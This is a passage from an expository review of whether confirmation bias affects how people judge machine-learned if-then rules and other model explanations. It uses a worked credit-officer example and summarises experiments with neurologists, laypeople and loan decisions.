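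The officer's example can show how much this defence justifies. Suppose half of all branches have sound records, which always lead to the correct rule, and the other half have miscoded records, which are equally likely to produce a rule for or against her belief. A contrary rule then appears 25% of the time if her belief is true and 75% of the time if it is false, which gives the likelihood ratio of 1/3 used above. The next table shows what she should expect from 200 such situations if she is 90% sure of her belief.

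| Rule she receives | Her belief is | Records sound | Records miscoded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts her belief | True | 0 | 45 |
| Contradicts her belief | False | 10 | 5 |
| Agrees with her belief | True | 90 | 45 |
| Agrees with her belief | False | 0 | 5 |

Only 10 of the 60 contrary rules (17%) come from sound records, compared with 90 of the 140 agreeable ones (64%). So before she knows anything else about the branches, she is right to trust the records behind an agreeable rule far more. A similar gap in people's ratings, such as the one Lord or Koehler found, is therefore not enough to show bias.

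In the same table, her belief is true in 45 of the 60 cases with a contrary rule, so she has to lower her confidence to 75%, even though she thinks the records are probably miscoded. She may stay at 90% only if she checks the records and finds them miscoded, because her belief is true in 45 of those 50 cases. If she finds them sound, she has to give the belief up. (Real records are never so decisive, since even good data can mislead by chance.) An implausible rule is worth checking, but the decision should then depend on what the check finds.

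She is more likely to find a fault when she checks a contrary rule, so it makes sense to start with those. But if she checked only those, she would miss the 50 agreeable rules that also came from miscoded records.

### What the defence leaves unexplained

This defence does not cover belief bias in syllogisms. The participants had to assume that the premises were true, and whether a conclusion follows from them does not depend on whether it is believable, though an unbelievable conclusion could be a reason to check the logic again. The same applies to working out what a rule means or counting how many of the loans it covers defaulted.

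The defence also does not cover repeated objections, since, as Edwards and Smith observe, making the same point twice does not strengthen a case. They add that the extra scrutiny is fully rational only if people reached their prior beliefs sensibly, which they doubt for issues such as abortion. In *Time for an update*, Schreiner (2024) found that psychology novices who rated their own expertise more highly revised their beliefs less in response to ambiguous evidence. These participants lacked the expertise that might have justified holding firm.

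Evidence can be unwelcome without being especially implausible. Edwards and Smith describe an experiment in which Kunda gave people arguments linking caffeine to a disease that supposedly affected only women. Women found the arguments weaker than men did, although women presumably had no more reason to expect the arguments to be false. It is more likely that they wanted the arguments to be false, which is not a reason to discount evidence under Bayes' rule.

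Participants in the capital punishment experiments revised their beliefs in a sensible direction, but the measured shifts cannot show whether they revised them by the right amount, because the invented studies had no agreed likelihood ratio.

### Counting the same belief twice

The officer misuses plausibility if she counts her belief more than once. Suppose she sees the contrary rule and correctly concludes that the records have only a 17% chance of being sound. She then decides that such poor evidence should count for little, and weighs the rule using 17% instead of the original 50%. A contrary rule now appears only 1.4 times as likely if her belief is false as if it is true (58% against 42%). Her odds fall from 9:1 to about 6.4:1, so she ends up 87% confident in her belief instead of 75%. She has counted her belief twice, because the 17% already depended on her starting odds.

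The error also makes her give too much weight to a rule that agrees with her. If she raises her estimate of the chance that the records are sound to 64% and then recalculates, the rule seems 4.6 times as likely if she is right as if she is wrong, when the correct figure is three. Suppose she receives one rule that agrees with her and one that disagrees, from different branches, and judges both this way from her original opinion. She ends at 97%, although the two rules should have cancelled out and left her at 90%. A colleague who started at 10% and made the same mistake would end at 3%. Double counting can therefore produce the polarization that Lord's students reported, in people who each believe they are weighing the evidence fairly.

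A prior belief can be counted twice when one person assesses a rule and others decide whether to accept it. For example, a bank officer may mark a rule as weak because it contradicts what everyone at the bank believes about temporary workers. A committee that shares this belief then weighs the "weak" rule against it and rejects the rule. To avoid counting the belief twice, the committee would have to know whether the officer had found a fault in the records or only disliked the result.

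An officer reviewing a learned rule can also count the same data twice. If she formed her view of temporary workers while handling the bank's 1,000 loans, a rule learned from those loans is not independent support for her view, because her starting odds already reflect much of that evidence. A rule learned at a branch whose loans she has never seen would be a better test.

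## Experiments in which people judged learned rules

Researchers have shown people rules that an algorithm learned from data and asked which ones they would use or find believable. People tended to prefer rules that matched their expectations. However, the main experiments compared rules of about equal quality, so they cannot show whether this preference leads people to accept bad rules.

### Two neurologists and 32 rule lists

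Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (1997), in *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases*, wanted to help doctors recognise dementia early. They used records from an Alzheimer's disease research registry that gave each patient's age, sex, years of education and answers to two short cognitive tests. One question asks the patient to recall a name and address several minutes after hearing them. Doctors usually just compare the total score with a cut-off. In the team's earlier work, several kinds of learned model had all beaten the cut-off, with similar accuracy. This made rules attractive, because a practitioner can follow them easily.

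However, the rules made little medical sense. One decision list, learned from 300 records, classified patients as normal if they had more than five years of education and knew neither the date nor the name of a nearby street. It also classified patients over 86 as normal if they needed more than two attempts to repeat the address.

Pazzani and colleagues give two reasons why a learner picks such conditions. It chooses the last conditions in a rule using only the few patients who meet the earlier ones, and a small group is more likely to contain a coincidence. Several conditions may also fit the data about equally well, and the learner takes whichever scores highest.

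To address this, the researchers added what they call monotonicity constraints. For each variable, the user states whether a higher value makes dementia more or less likely, and the learner skips any condition that contradicts this. For example, more errors in recalling the address can then count only as a sign of impairment. The researchers ran the learner 50 times with and without the constraints, each time training on 210 patients and testing on another 105. Accuracy was 90.7% with the constraints and 90.6% without them. The unconstrained lists had an average of 4.65 conditions, 2.13 of which contradicted the stated directions. The constrained lists had an average of 4.30 conditions, none of which contradicted them.

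To find out whether doctors cared, the researchers learned 16 lists of each kind from random subsets of the records and printed each on its own sheet. Two neurologists read the sheets in random order and rated from 0 to 10 how willing they would be to follow each list when screening patients. One had worked on the project for about a year and knew that it aimed to produce comprehensible rules. The other had no connection with the project and did not know its goals.

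| Average rating | Without constraints | With constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Neurologist on the project | 3.25 | 5.56 |
| Outside neurologist | 0.25 | 2.38 |

Both preferred the constrained lists by more than two points, a difference that chance would very rarely produce. Their ratings were more closely related to the number of wrong-way conditions (absolute correlations of 0.43 and 0.62) than to the number of conditions or rules (0.28 at most). This is good evidence about how these two people would rate similar lists, but two people are too few to represent neurologists in general. Even when the lists agreed with medical knowledge, the outside neurologist rated them only 2.38 out of 10, which is close to a refusal.

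The same three researchers extended the work to a second problem, assessing the risk of intellectual disability, in *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts* (2001). The constrained rules were again at least as accurate, and experts were on average more willing to use them. In *From Computer Data to Human Knowledge*, a description of his research programme, Pazzani makes the broader point that experts are often reluctant to trust an accurate model if it does not use the tests and intermediate conclusions they have grown to trust.

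### Why the preference was not an error

The neurologists preferred rules that matched their beliefs, but those rules were no less accurate than the others. If two lists of rules fit the data equally well, then under Bayes' rule the choice between them depends only on prior knowledge. A neurologist who knows that healthy people can usually give the date should prefer the list consistent with that knowledge.

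The accuracies were equal only on average, so some of the 32 lists must have been more accurate than others. Pazzani and colleagues related the ratings to each list's length and number of wrong-way conditions, but not to its accuracy. To find errors in the experts' judgment, they would have needed to compare less accurate lists that agreed with the experts' beliefs with more accurate lists that agreed less, such as constrained lists learned from 50 patients and unconstrained ones learned from 200. An expert who saw the test results and still preferred the constrained lists would be giving too much weight to her beliefs.

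A condition can also point in the expected direction and still be a poor guide. One constrained list, which the researchers print as an example of the improvement, ends with a rule that classes anyone with more than 17 years of education as normal. More education is associated with a lower risk of dementia, so the condition passes the constraint. But the list would class a patient with 18 years of education as normal even if they failed every question. The constraint removes only coincidences in the data that contradict medical opinion, so others can remain.

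Constraints also limit whether a learned rule can count as evidence for a user's belief. If she has told the learner that dementia becomes more likely with age, every list that uses age will match her belief whatever the records show, so the list cannot confirm it. Pazzani and colleagues also tried the opposite constraints, such as telling the learner that dementia becomes less likely with age. Accuracy fell to 88.1%. The drop was statistically significant, so the data did favour the medical view, but a user who was wrong about every variable would have received lists that matched her beliefs and were only 2.5 percentage points less accurate. C4.5, a standard decision-tree learner without constraints, reached 86.7% on the same data.

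Researchers still use the technique. In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Buyyounouski and Bayati (2025) describe a similar problem in models that predict prostate cancer outcomes. Such a model may fail to predict steadily worse survival as the cancer stage rises, even with everything else about the patient held fixed. They trace the mismatch to underspecification, meaning that many different models can fit the same data about equally well. They collected clinical knowledge through a survey and built it into the model as constraints.

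The survey measured clinicians' prior beliefs, while the dementia study did not measure prior belief separately for its two raters. But Buyyounouski and Bayati used the answers to correct the model, not to compare how clinicians with different beliefs judged it. They also studied prediction models in general rather than if-then rules. If the clinicians who answered such a survey later reviewed the constrained model, they would find their own opinions in it, so their approval would be little evidence that those opinions were right.

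### The asthma rule

The best-known example of experts rejecting a learned rule is a case history, not an experiment. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One learned rule implied that asthma lowered the risk. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, and they could explain the pattern. Hospitals treated asthmatic patients more intensively, which had brought their death rate below that of other patients.

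The rule accurately summarized the records. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of patients without asthma died and 5% of those with asthma, but that 20% of the asthmatic patients would have died under ordinary treatment. Repeating the count on new patients would not expose the problem, because hospitals would have treated them the same way. But if a hospital used the rule to decide who could go without intensive treatment, asthmatic patients' risk of death would rise from 5% to 20%. Only someone who knew how the hospitals treated asthmatic patients could foresee this.

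The doctors accepted that fewer asthmatic patients had died and found out why, and the reason showed that the rule was unsafe for deciding on treatment. This was sounder than simply throwing out a surprising result. A direction constraint would have hidden the problem, because the learner would never have produced a rule in which asthma lowered the risk. If the records also listed inhaler use, and nobody had set a direction for it, the learner could have used that instead and reintroduced the same distortion in a less obvious form. Pazzani and colleagues acknowledge part of this drawback when they write that violations of expectation might lead to new insights if researchers tried to explain them.

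An equally wrong rule that sounded right would have had a much better chance of acceptance. Suppose that doctors had also treated most patients under 40 intensively, because young people hospitalized with pneumonia are often severely ill, and that the death rates matched those in the asthma example. The rule "if under 40, then lower risk" would contain the same mistake and could do the same harm. But doctors expect younger patients to do better, so they would have no reason to ask about treatment.

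Prior knowledge therefore helps reviewers catch errors that surprise them much more than errors that match their expectations. As with the miscoded branch records, reviewers who investigate only surprises will miss the second kind, however expert they are. They may also overestimate how well their review works, because every error they know about is one that surprised them. The asthma rule became a well-known example because somebody noticed it, but a plausible rule with the same fault would have gone unnoticed.

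### Which of two rules sounds more plausible

The largest set of judgments comes from Fürnkranz and colleagues, who collected 2,958 judgments from 390 people with no special expertise in the United States, Britain and Canada. They recruited participants through an online platform and paid them a few cents per judgment. Participants mostly compared two learned rules that predicted the same outcome and rated which was more plausible, on a five-point scale from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other. The researchers told participants that they did not need to check whether the rules were correct.

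The rules concerned mushrooms, films, traffic accidents in different countries and the quality of living in cities. The researchers chose these subjects so that participants could understand a rule but could not reliably judge whether it was true. Each pair contained a shorter and a longer rule that covered a similar number of cases and usually had similar confidence. In one pair, the shorter rule identified a mushroom as edible using a single condition about its odour, while the longer rule used four conditions about its gills, stalk, ring and spores.

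In the first experiment, 258 people made 1,002 judgments without seeing any statistics. The last column gives the correlation between a rule's length and people's preference for it (Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1). A positive number means people tended to prefer the longer rule.

| Subject | Pairs of rules | Judgments | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents | 80 | 408 | 0.05 |
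| Quality of living | 36 | 184 | 0.20 |
| Films | 32 | 160 | −0.01 |
| Mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 |

Only the figures for quality of living and mushrooms were statistically significant. People did not prefer short rules on any subject, although designers of learning algorithms often assume that shorter rules are easier to interpret. The mushroom result is the strongest, but it comes from only ten pairs of rules. The analysis treated each judgment as independent evidence, so it may overstate the certainty that the result would hold for other mushroom rules.

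The preference for length may depend partly on how well people know the subject. In a study by Allahyari and Lavesson, cited by Fürnkranz and colleagues, 100 students compared models learned from two data sets. They found larger models easier to understand for employment, which they were expected to know well, and smaller models easier for contact lenses, which they were expected to know little about. The study took into account knowledge of the subject, which is different from having an opinion that a rule can confirm or contradict.

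### Misreading "and" and ignoring support

Readers who take "and" as combining groups, as some of Hertwig's participants did, will think that an extra condition makes a rule apply to more cases, not fewer. To see whether this explained the preference for longer rules, Fürnkranz and colleagues repeated the experiment on two topics with extra test questions. In each, one rule had conditions that excluded each other, so it could not apply to anything, and the correct answer was the other rule.

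The share of people who failed the entry quiz rose from 11% to 31% for quality of living and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms. Among those who passed, the preference for longer rules disappeared for quality of living (−0.03) but remained for mushrooms (0.28). Misreading "and" therefore probably explains part of the preference, but not all of it. The harder quiz may also have removed people who were careless in other ways, so it is hard to say how much of the change was due to misreading "and".

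The misreading could also make a rule seem to support a belief when it does not. The bank's loan rule covers only people who are on temporary contracts and have missed a payment. A credit officer who already believes that all temporary workers are risky, and who reads the "and" as combining two groups, would take the rule as confirmation. Fürnkranz and colleagues did not test for this.

Their third experiment gave participants the figures that reviewers usually see. It used the 32 pairs of film rules, which differed most in confidence and support. In one pair, the first rule predicted that English-language films would get bad ratings and was right about 518 of 995 films (52%). The second applied only to English-language films that came out in 2010 and was right about 29 of 55 (53%). The second rule has slightly higher confidence but much less data behind it, so its standard 95% interval is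 wider (about 40% to 65%, compared with about 49% to 55% for the first).

| | Figures hidden | Figures shown |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of preference with confidence | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Correlation of preference with support | −0.07 | −0.08 |

Once participants saw the figures, they tended to prefer the rule with higher confidence, but support made no detectable difference. This result, from learned rules, agrees with the prediction that people neglect sample size. With only 160 judgments in each group, though, a small effect of support could have gone undetected. The zero in the first column means that without figures, participants' sense of what was plausible gave no indication of which rule was right more often. The participants were laypeople judging films, and an experienced credit officer might do better with loans.

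Kliegr's doctoral thesis, *Effect of Cognitive Biases on Human Understanding of Rule-Based Machine Learning Models* (2017), reports the work on rule pairs and an online repetition of the Linda problem, with two modified versions. In the original, Tversky and Kahneman described a politically active woman called Linda and asked which was more probable, that she was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. In their study, 85% chose the second, committing the conjunction fallacy. The problem is relevant to rules because it shows that an extra detail can make a description more convincing while making it less likely to be true, although Linda is a character in a story rather than a case covered by a learned rule.

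Across both experiments, Kliegr found evidence that people neglect sample size. He found limited evidence for several other effects, including misreading "and" and the weak evidence effect, in which people believe a conclusion less after seeing a weak argument for it. He also discusses confirmation bias in his thesis, but does not list it among the biases with experimental support.

### When one condition fits expectations

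Fürnkranz and colleagues acknowledge that they largely ignored background knowledge and that none of their participants were experts. One of their experiments still comes close to measuring prior belief. In a separate task, they asked people whether a single condition, such as an Academy Award or nomination, would contribute to a good or a bad rating for a film, and how strongly. They then checked whether people had preferred the rules whose conditions seemed more relevant.

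In most of the subject areas, people tended to prefer rules whose conditions they considered relevant. For quality of living, preference had a correlation of 0.29 with the average relevance of a rule's conditions and 0.31 with the relevance of its most relevant condition. For mushrooms, participants also rated the relevance of each attribute, such as cap shape. Preference rose with the relevance of the most relevant attribute (0.27) but fell slightly with the average (−0.11). One condition that people consider important may therefore be enough to make a rule convincing, even if the others add little. Traffic accidents were the exception, perhaps because those rules mostly used groups of countries that correlate with accident rates but don't cause them.

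This could also help explain why people sometimes preferred longer rules. If each condition has a 30% chance of seeming important to a reader, a rule with four conditions has a 76% chance of containing at least one that does.

Fürnkranz and colleagues report a similar pattern in earlier studies of rules about cities. People gave high ratings to a rule that predicted a high quality of living in cities that had hosted the Summer Olympics. They gave low ratings to one that predicted it from the number of bands and of airlines founded in 2000, although both rules separated the cities well. People also trusted a rule more if its conditions belonged together. For example, they preferred a rule about European capitals of culture with many book publishers to one about capitals of culture where many airlines had started. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) found that people's trust in a model depended heavily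 on whether the rules they saw included the features they expected.

The relevance ratings measure what people in general thought about a condition, not what each participant believed before choosing between two rules, so they cannot show whether two people with opposite opinions would have chosen differently. The paired rules were also about equally good, so choosing the one with the more relevant condition was not a mistake, and neither was the neurologists' preference for the constrained lists.

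The finding suggests how the loan rule's contract condition could survive a review even though it doesn't help predict who defaults. A reviewer with no opinion about contracts may accept the whole rule because the missed payment condition makes sense to her, while the credit officer may accept it because of the contract condition. The credit officer could find another rule just as convincing if it combined temporary contracts with a coincidental pattern in the bank's records, even though neither condition would help predict defaults.

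## Whether rules bias reviewers more than other formats do

The neurologists and laypeople who judged learned rules saw no other format. They might have liked familiar conditions just as much in a list of feature weights or a set of example cases. To find out whether rules increase confirmation bias, researchers have to show the same models in at least two formats to people whose beliefs they know. No published experiment on learned rules seems to have done this. Several compared formats without recording what participants believed, and other studies examined belief using explanations that were not rules.

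### How to measure amplification

Suppose a bank asks its credit officers to accept or reject a series of models. Some models are correct and some are wrong, and both kinds include models that agree with the officers' beliefs and models that contradict them. Half the officers see each model as a rule, and the other half see it as feature weights. These invented figures show how often the officers accept the wrong models.

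| Wrong models | Shown as rules | Shown as feature weights |
|---|---|---|
| Agree with the officers' beliefs | 60% | 50% |
| Contradict the officers' beliefs | 30% | 30% |
| Gap | 30 points | 20 points |

Belief affects the officers in both formats, but more with rules. Let *R*₊ and *R*₋ be the acceptance rates for belief-consistent and contrary models shown as rules, and *W*₊ and *W*₋ the same rates for feature weights. Then

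amplification = (*R*₊ − *R*₋) − (*W*₊ − *W*₋),

which here is 30 − 20, or 10 percentage points.

As with the ratings of research reports, a gap within one format does not prove bias, because an officer who followed Bayes' rule might also accept more models that agree with her beliefs than models that contradict them. But she would judge a model the same way in either format, so her gap would be the same in both and her amplification would be zero.

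Acceptance rates for correct models show how the format changes officers' judgments. Suppose officers accept 90% of the correct models that match their beliefs when these are presented as rules and 80% when they are presented as weights, but accept 60% of the correct models that contradict their beliefs in either format. Amplification is then 10 points for correct models too, which means that rules make officers more willing to accept any model that agrees with them. If officers instead accept correct models at the same rates in both formats, rules have only added mistakes.

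To compare the two formats fairly, both have to describe the same model. A designer could rewrite the loan rule as a points score that gives one point for a missed payment and one for a temporary contract, and predicts default at two points. The score and the rule would then agree on every loan. Fitting new weights to the bank's records would produce a different model, because the temporary contract would get a weight close to zero. Officers might then prefer one display because it shows a better model.

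Researchers also need a way to vary belief without changing the model. They could ask loan officers who distrust temporary workers and loan officers who trust them to review the same rule, which would fit one group's beliefs and contradict the other's. Ideally, they would record the officers' opinions some weeks earlier, as Edwards and Smith did with their students, so that the survey does not put the topic in the officers' minds.

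Percentage points can mislead when acceptance is close to 0% or 100%. For example, officers might accept 90% of belief-consistent models and 80% of contrary ones when they see rules, but 60% and 45% when they see weights. The gap in percentage points is larger with weights, at 15 points compared with 10. The gap in odds is larger with rules, where the odds of acceptance are 2.25 times as high for belief-consistent models as for contrary ones, compared with 1.8 times with weights. Researchers should therefore choose a scale before they see the results.

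### Understanding, trust and overreliance

Most experiments on explanation formats measure comprehension, trust or overreliance, rather than whether a format amplifies confirmation bias. Experimenters usually test comprehension by asking people to predict what a model will do with a new case. They measure trust with a questionnaire or by counting how often people agree with the model. Overreliance means following a model when it is wrong.

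A format can increase overreliance without amplifying bias. If the officers accepted 70% of the wrong belief-consistent rules and 50% of the wrong contrary ones, they would make far more mistakes than with feature weights, but the gap between the two rates would be 20 points in both formats. A format can also reduce overreliance while amplifying bias. If the officers accepted 50% and 10%, they would make fewer mistakes with rules than with weights, but the gap would be 40 points. A bank that looked only at the number of mistakes would then choose rules, even though prior belief matters more in that format.

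Comprehension is less closely related to bias. An officer can understand the loan rule perfectly and still approve it without scrutiny because she agrees with it. Comprehension still matters indirectly, because someone who cannot follow an explanation may rely on her own opinion instead.

Many of these experiments also ask people to decide individual cases with a model's help. Following a wrong prediction about one applicant is different from approving the model for use on all applicants.

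### Loan decisions with four kinds of explanation

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, compared rules with three other kinds of explanation. They split 288 people into six groups and asked them to accept or reject loan applications from a public data set. The model, a random forest, had been right on about 83% of its test cases. One group had no help, and another saw the model's prediction, its certainty about that prediction and its overall accuracy. Each of the other four groups saw all this plus one kind of explanation: three similar applicants, a set of feature weights, an if-then rule or three counterfactual explanations. The rules came from Anchors, which explains single predictions, and were shown with their precision and the share of cases they covered.

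Participants practised on eight applications with feedback and then decided another eight without it, for a small bonus per correct decision. The researchers chose the applications so that the model was wrong about three of the eight.

Cau and Spano expected feature weights to produce the most accurate decisions, but the result did not meet the threshold of 0.01 they had set to allow for several tests (*p* = 0.035). Counterfactual explanations came closer (*p* = 0.015), and rules showed no comparable effect. Cau and Spano still write in their abstract that counterfactual explanations improved accuracy, but only a later exploratory analysis supports that claim, so it needs a new test.

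Comprehension is a poor substitute for other measures. For example, the counterfactual group rated their explanations as harder to understand than the feature-weight group rated theirs, but their decisions were no less accurate.

Overreliance was high. Between 72% and 85% of the participants who had the model's help followed each of its three wrong predictions. When the researchers analysed right and wrong predictions separately, the significant differences they reported all concerned counterfactual explanations. The experiment therefore gives no sign that rules make people follow wrong predictions more than other explanations do, but with about 48 people in each group, it could easily have missed a modest difference.

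Participants may well have had their own opinions about the applicants. In one case the model correctly recommended rejection, with low certainty, and 44% of participants followed it. In another it wrongly recommended acceptance, also with low certainty, and 72% followed it. People may have disliked refusing loans, or the second applicant may have looked better on paper. Participants also ranked the applicant's details as more important to their decisions than the explanation, so their own views could have had a large influence. One person who saw rules wrote that the rules helped to check a personal evaluation of the application.

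The experiment cannot show how those views interacted with the format, because participants saw the model's prediction together with the application and never recorded an initial judgment. Cau and Spano acknowledge that this makes it hard to separate independent reasoning from reliance on the model. Most participants also had little experience of loan decisions, so they probably lacked the firm convictions of a credit officer.

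### Rules compared with examples

Cau and Spano describe an earlier study of stock-market decisions by Cau and colleagues (2023), which compared examples, feature weights and rules. When the model was highly certain but wrong, people relied on it more if they saw examples than if they saw weights or rules. If people found rules especially persuasive, they should have followed wrong predictions more often when they saw rules, and the study did not find this.

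*Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa et al., 2021) compared rules with examples as explanations in a system that advises people on managing diabetes. Rules slightly improved participants' understanding of the system, but both kinds of explanation seemed to persuade people to follow its advice even when it was wrong. Neither led to better decisions than no explanation.

Both studies measured average reliance, which could hide an effect of belief. Suppose rules made people more likely to follow wrong advice they agreed with and more likely to reject wrong advice they disagreed with. The two changes could cancel out, leaving the same average as with examples. To detect them, the researchers would have had to sort the advice by whether each participant already agreed with it.

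### Rules against weights, with the labels hidden

*Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compares rules with feature weights, and its formats are the closest to those in the bank example. The researchers trained neural networks to classify wines by quality and mushrooms by whether they were edible, using six attributes for each task. They built two surrogates for each network, a small decision tree (the rules) and a weighted sum (the weights). Each surrogate agreed with its network on 90% of the cases selected for the experiment.

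In the main study, 340 people saw rules, weights or a random mixture of both. They first predicted the network's output for 40 cases, then tried to change its output in another 40 by altering a single attribute. They saw the explanation in half of the trials and had to rely on memory in the others. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions in the first task.

| | Rules visible | Rules from memory | Weights visible | Weights from memory |
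|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 78.7 | 63.9 | 65.6 | No significant change |
| Wine | 74.8 | 63.9 | No significant change | 72.3 |

Rules worked better than weights for mushrooms while people could see them, and weights worked better for wine when people had to rely on memory. Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest that rules suited the mushroom data because the attributes' effects did not simply add up and because the tree was slightly smaller. When people had to change the network's output, weights were again better for wine (43.6% against 26.8%), and the formats did not differ significantly for mushrooms. Earlier comparisons were also mixed, according to their review, with some favouring rules and others weights.

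We can learn little about prior belief from these results, because the researchers tried to exclude it. In a preliminary study with 24 students, they replaced labels such as "poisonous" and "poor quality" with "Type 1" and "Type 2" to reduce the influence of what participants already knew. The survey screens they reproduce use the same labels. Someone who believes that a certain kind of mushroom is dangerous therefore cannot easily tell whether a rule about "Type 2" agrees with that belief.

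The researchers left the attribute names visible, so they did not completely remove prior belief. Participants knew they were judging wine, and one attribute was called "vinegar taint", so some may have guessed which type was the bad one. The researchers did not record such guesses, and any influence the guesses had would be impossible to separate from the effects of the format.

Other researchers have excluded prior beliefs even more thoroughly. In 2019 Slack and colleagues found that people could follow decision trees more easily than logistic regression, a standard way of fitting weights. Their participants worked with recipes and medicines for aliens, which nobody has convictions about. This is a sensible way to study comprehension, but it means that some of the most direct comparisons of rules and weights cannot show whether rules amplify confirmation bias.

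The students in the preliminary study thought aloud, and their comments suggest how each format might still allow confirmation bias. Some who saw feature weights ignored their size and remembered only whether an attribute pushed towards Type 1 or Type 2. A credit officer who read weights this way would notice that temporary contracts count towards default, which she already believed, but might miss that the weight was tiny, so the weights would do less to correct her than one would expect from the numbers.

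Students recalling a tree sometimes remembered the wrong attribute or cut-off. In the main study, accuracy with rules also fell when people could no longer see them. If reviewers fill such gaps with what seems plausible, their prior beliefs may influence them more with rules than with weights when they discuss a model from memory. This is a guess about learned rules, because the neutral labels gave participants little reason to find one answer more plausible than another. Reviewers could avoid the problem by keeping the rule in view.

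### Belief bias in explanations without rules

Confirmation bias can also occur with formats other than rules. In *Expl(AI)ned*, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) showed feature weights to laypeople playing an investment game and to property professionals estimating asking prices for German apartments. Participants changed their own ideas about which information mattered, but unevenly, in line with confirmation bias, so misconceptions could persist and even accumulate. The studies included no rules, so they cannot show whether rules would have made the changes more or less uneven.

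González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, studied how prior belief can distort comparisons between explanations. Their participants read a question and a short passage, then marked the words they thought a language model would give as its answer, whether or not that answer was right. One of the two models answered about three-quarters of the questions correctly, so its answers usually matched what a person would expect. The researchers had trained the other to answer with the first occurrence in the passage of the question's last word, a shortcut that was right about 15% of the time.

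Some participants saw no explanation, while others saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the model, according to either plain gradients or integrated gradients. Plain gradients measure how sensitive the answer is to a small change in each word. Integrated gradients add up that sensitivity along a path from a neutral input to the real one. Participants learned the model's answer after each attempt. The table shows how often they predicted it correctly, leaving out each person's first 15 attempts, which the researchers treated as practice.

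| Explanation | Mostly accurate model | Shortcut model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 16% | 29 points |
| Integrated gradients | 84% | 58% | 26 points |
| Plain gradients | 79% | 69% | 10 points |

Without highlights, participants who faced the shortcut model gave the true answer 48% of the time, three times as often as they gave the model's answer. Even with feedback, they did not discover the shortcut. Highlights helped a great deal, but the better method depended on the model. Integrated gradients worked better for the mostly accurate model, and plain gradients worked better for the shortcut model. A researcher who tested only the mostly accurate model would have recommended the method that was worse at revealing odd behaviour.

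The last column is similar to the two gaps in the measure of amplification, but uses correct predictions instead of acceptance. On that reading, belief mattered 16 points more with integrated gradients than with plain gradients. This comparison is rough because the two models differed in more than how well they matched people's expectations, and González and colleagues did not test the difference between the gaps. Both methods used the same format, highlighted words, and differed only in which words they picked. Changing the content alone may therefore change the gap considerably, so a comparison of rules with weights has to keep the content the same.

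In a second experiment, 48 people compared highlights from two models side by side and chose the one they expected to perform better. When the choice was between the accurate model and the shortcut model, they chose correctly 89% of the time with plain gradients and 95% with integrated gradients. The researchers then replaced the shortcut model with a mediocre one whose behaviour was less obviously strange. Participants still chose correctly 85% of the time with plain gradients, but only 52% with integrated gradients, about what guessing would give. Neither model now clearly violated their expectations, so they could no longer rely on those expectations to choose.

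González and colleagues did not test if-then rules, which might have helped with the shortcut model. The rule "If the last word of the question appears in the passage, the answer is its first appearance" describes that model almost completely, so a reader who could see it would have little need to guess the model's answers. Rules could therefore reduce the influence of belief on people's predictions about a model, though not necessarily on whether they accept it.

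### Attention when the model agrees

A format could also amplify bias by affecting how carefully people read. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) measured reading time in a task where people predicted whether university students would drop out. They analysed data from 283 participants, who made a first choice, saw a model's suggestion and then made a final choice for each of 15 students. Depending on the group, the suggestion came with no explanation or with feature weights shown as highlighting, a bar chart or text.

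When the suggestion matched their first choice, participants spent about 46% less time on their final choice (95% interval 38% to 52%) and hardly ever changed their minds. To check whether participants were reading the explanations, the researchers hid an instruction to pick the wrong answer in the explanation in some trials. Among participants who passed an ordinary attention check, 87% failed this one. The suggestion matched the participant's first choice in every such trial, so participants may have seen little reason to read on.

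This fits Edwards and Smith's finding that students spent longer on arguments they disagreed with. Spillner and colleagues tested for two-way interactions between the factors, and none was notable or significant. There was therefore no clear sign that agreement reduced reading time more with one display than with another, although people took longest with text.

The study behind this result tested three ways of presenting feature weights but no rules. The "beliefs" were first choices made only seconds earlier, about students the participants had never met. It may have been reasonable for participants to read less after agreement, since a second opinion that matches the first makes both more likely to be right, and accuracy did not rise with reading time. A credit officer who skims a rule because she agrees with it takes a greater risk, since approving one rule may affect thousands of loans.

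### Contradictory explanations

Kliegr and colleagues predicted that reviewers would cherry-pick when a learner returns contradictory rules. Gong, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea with explanations in ordinary prose in *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection*. Participants judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true. One kind of explanation covered a claim's language, such as its emotional tone, and another covered its social context, such as who made or shared it. In one condition, the two explanations supported opposite verdicts.

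Participants found the contradictory explanations useful, but the explanations did not make their judgments more accurate. Gong and colleagues suspected that people were relying on whichever of the two explanations supported their first impression. If so, these participants should have revised their initial decisions less often and become more confident in them than people who saw other explanations. The researchers found no strong evidence of this. Participants tended to keep their first decisions whatever explanation they saw, and the order of the two explanations made no significant difference.

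A second study gathered written comments from people who had seen contradictory explanations of claims about COVID-19 or politics. One participant said the explanations had reinforced an initial inclination to believe the claim. Others became more doubtful, or changed their minds after finding gaps in an argument that had seemed convincing at first. The comments show that cherry-picking sometimes happens, but they don't show that contradictions make it more common, and people don't always know what changed their minds.

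The null result is a reason not to assume that contradictory rules will amplify bias, but it does not refute the prediction. Participants rarely changed their decisions in any condition, so contradictory explanations could not have made them much more stubborn. Each participant also had only two explanations to choose from, whereas a rule learner may return hundreds of rules.

### The missing experiment

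A bank does not yet have experimental evidence that confirmation bias is a reason to prefer or avoid rules. Researchers could test this with existing methods. Bin Rawshan and colleagues already have trees and weights for the same networks. Other researchers could restore the real labels, recruit people with opposite opinions about the subject and ask them to accept or reject each model instead of predicting its output. Some models would need to have errors that participants could detect from the evidence they were shown.

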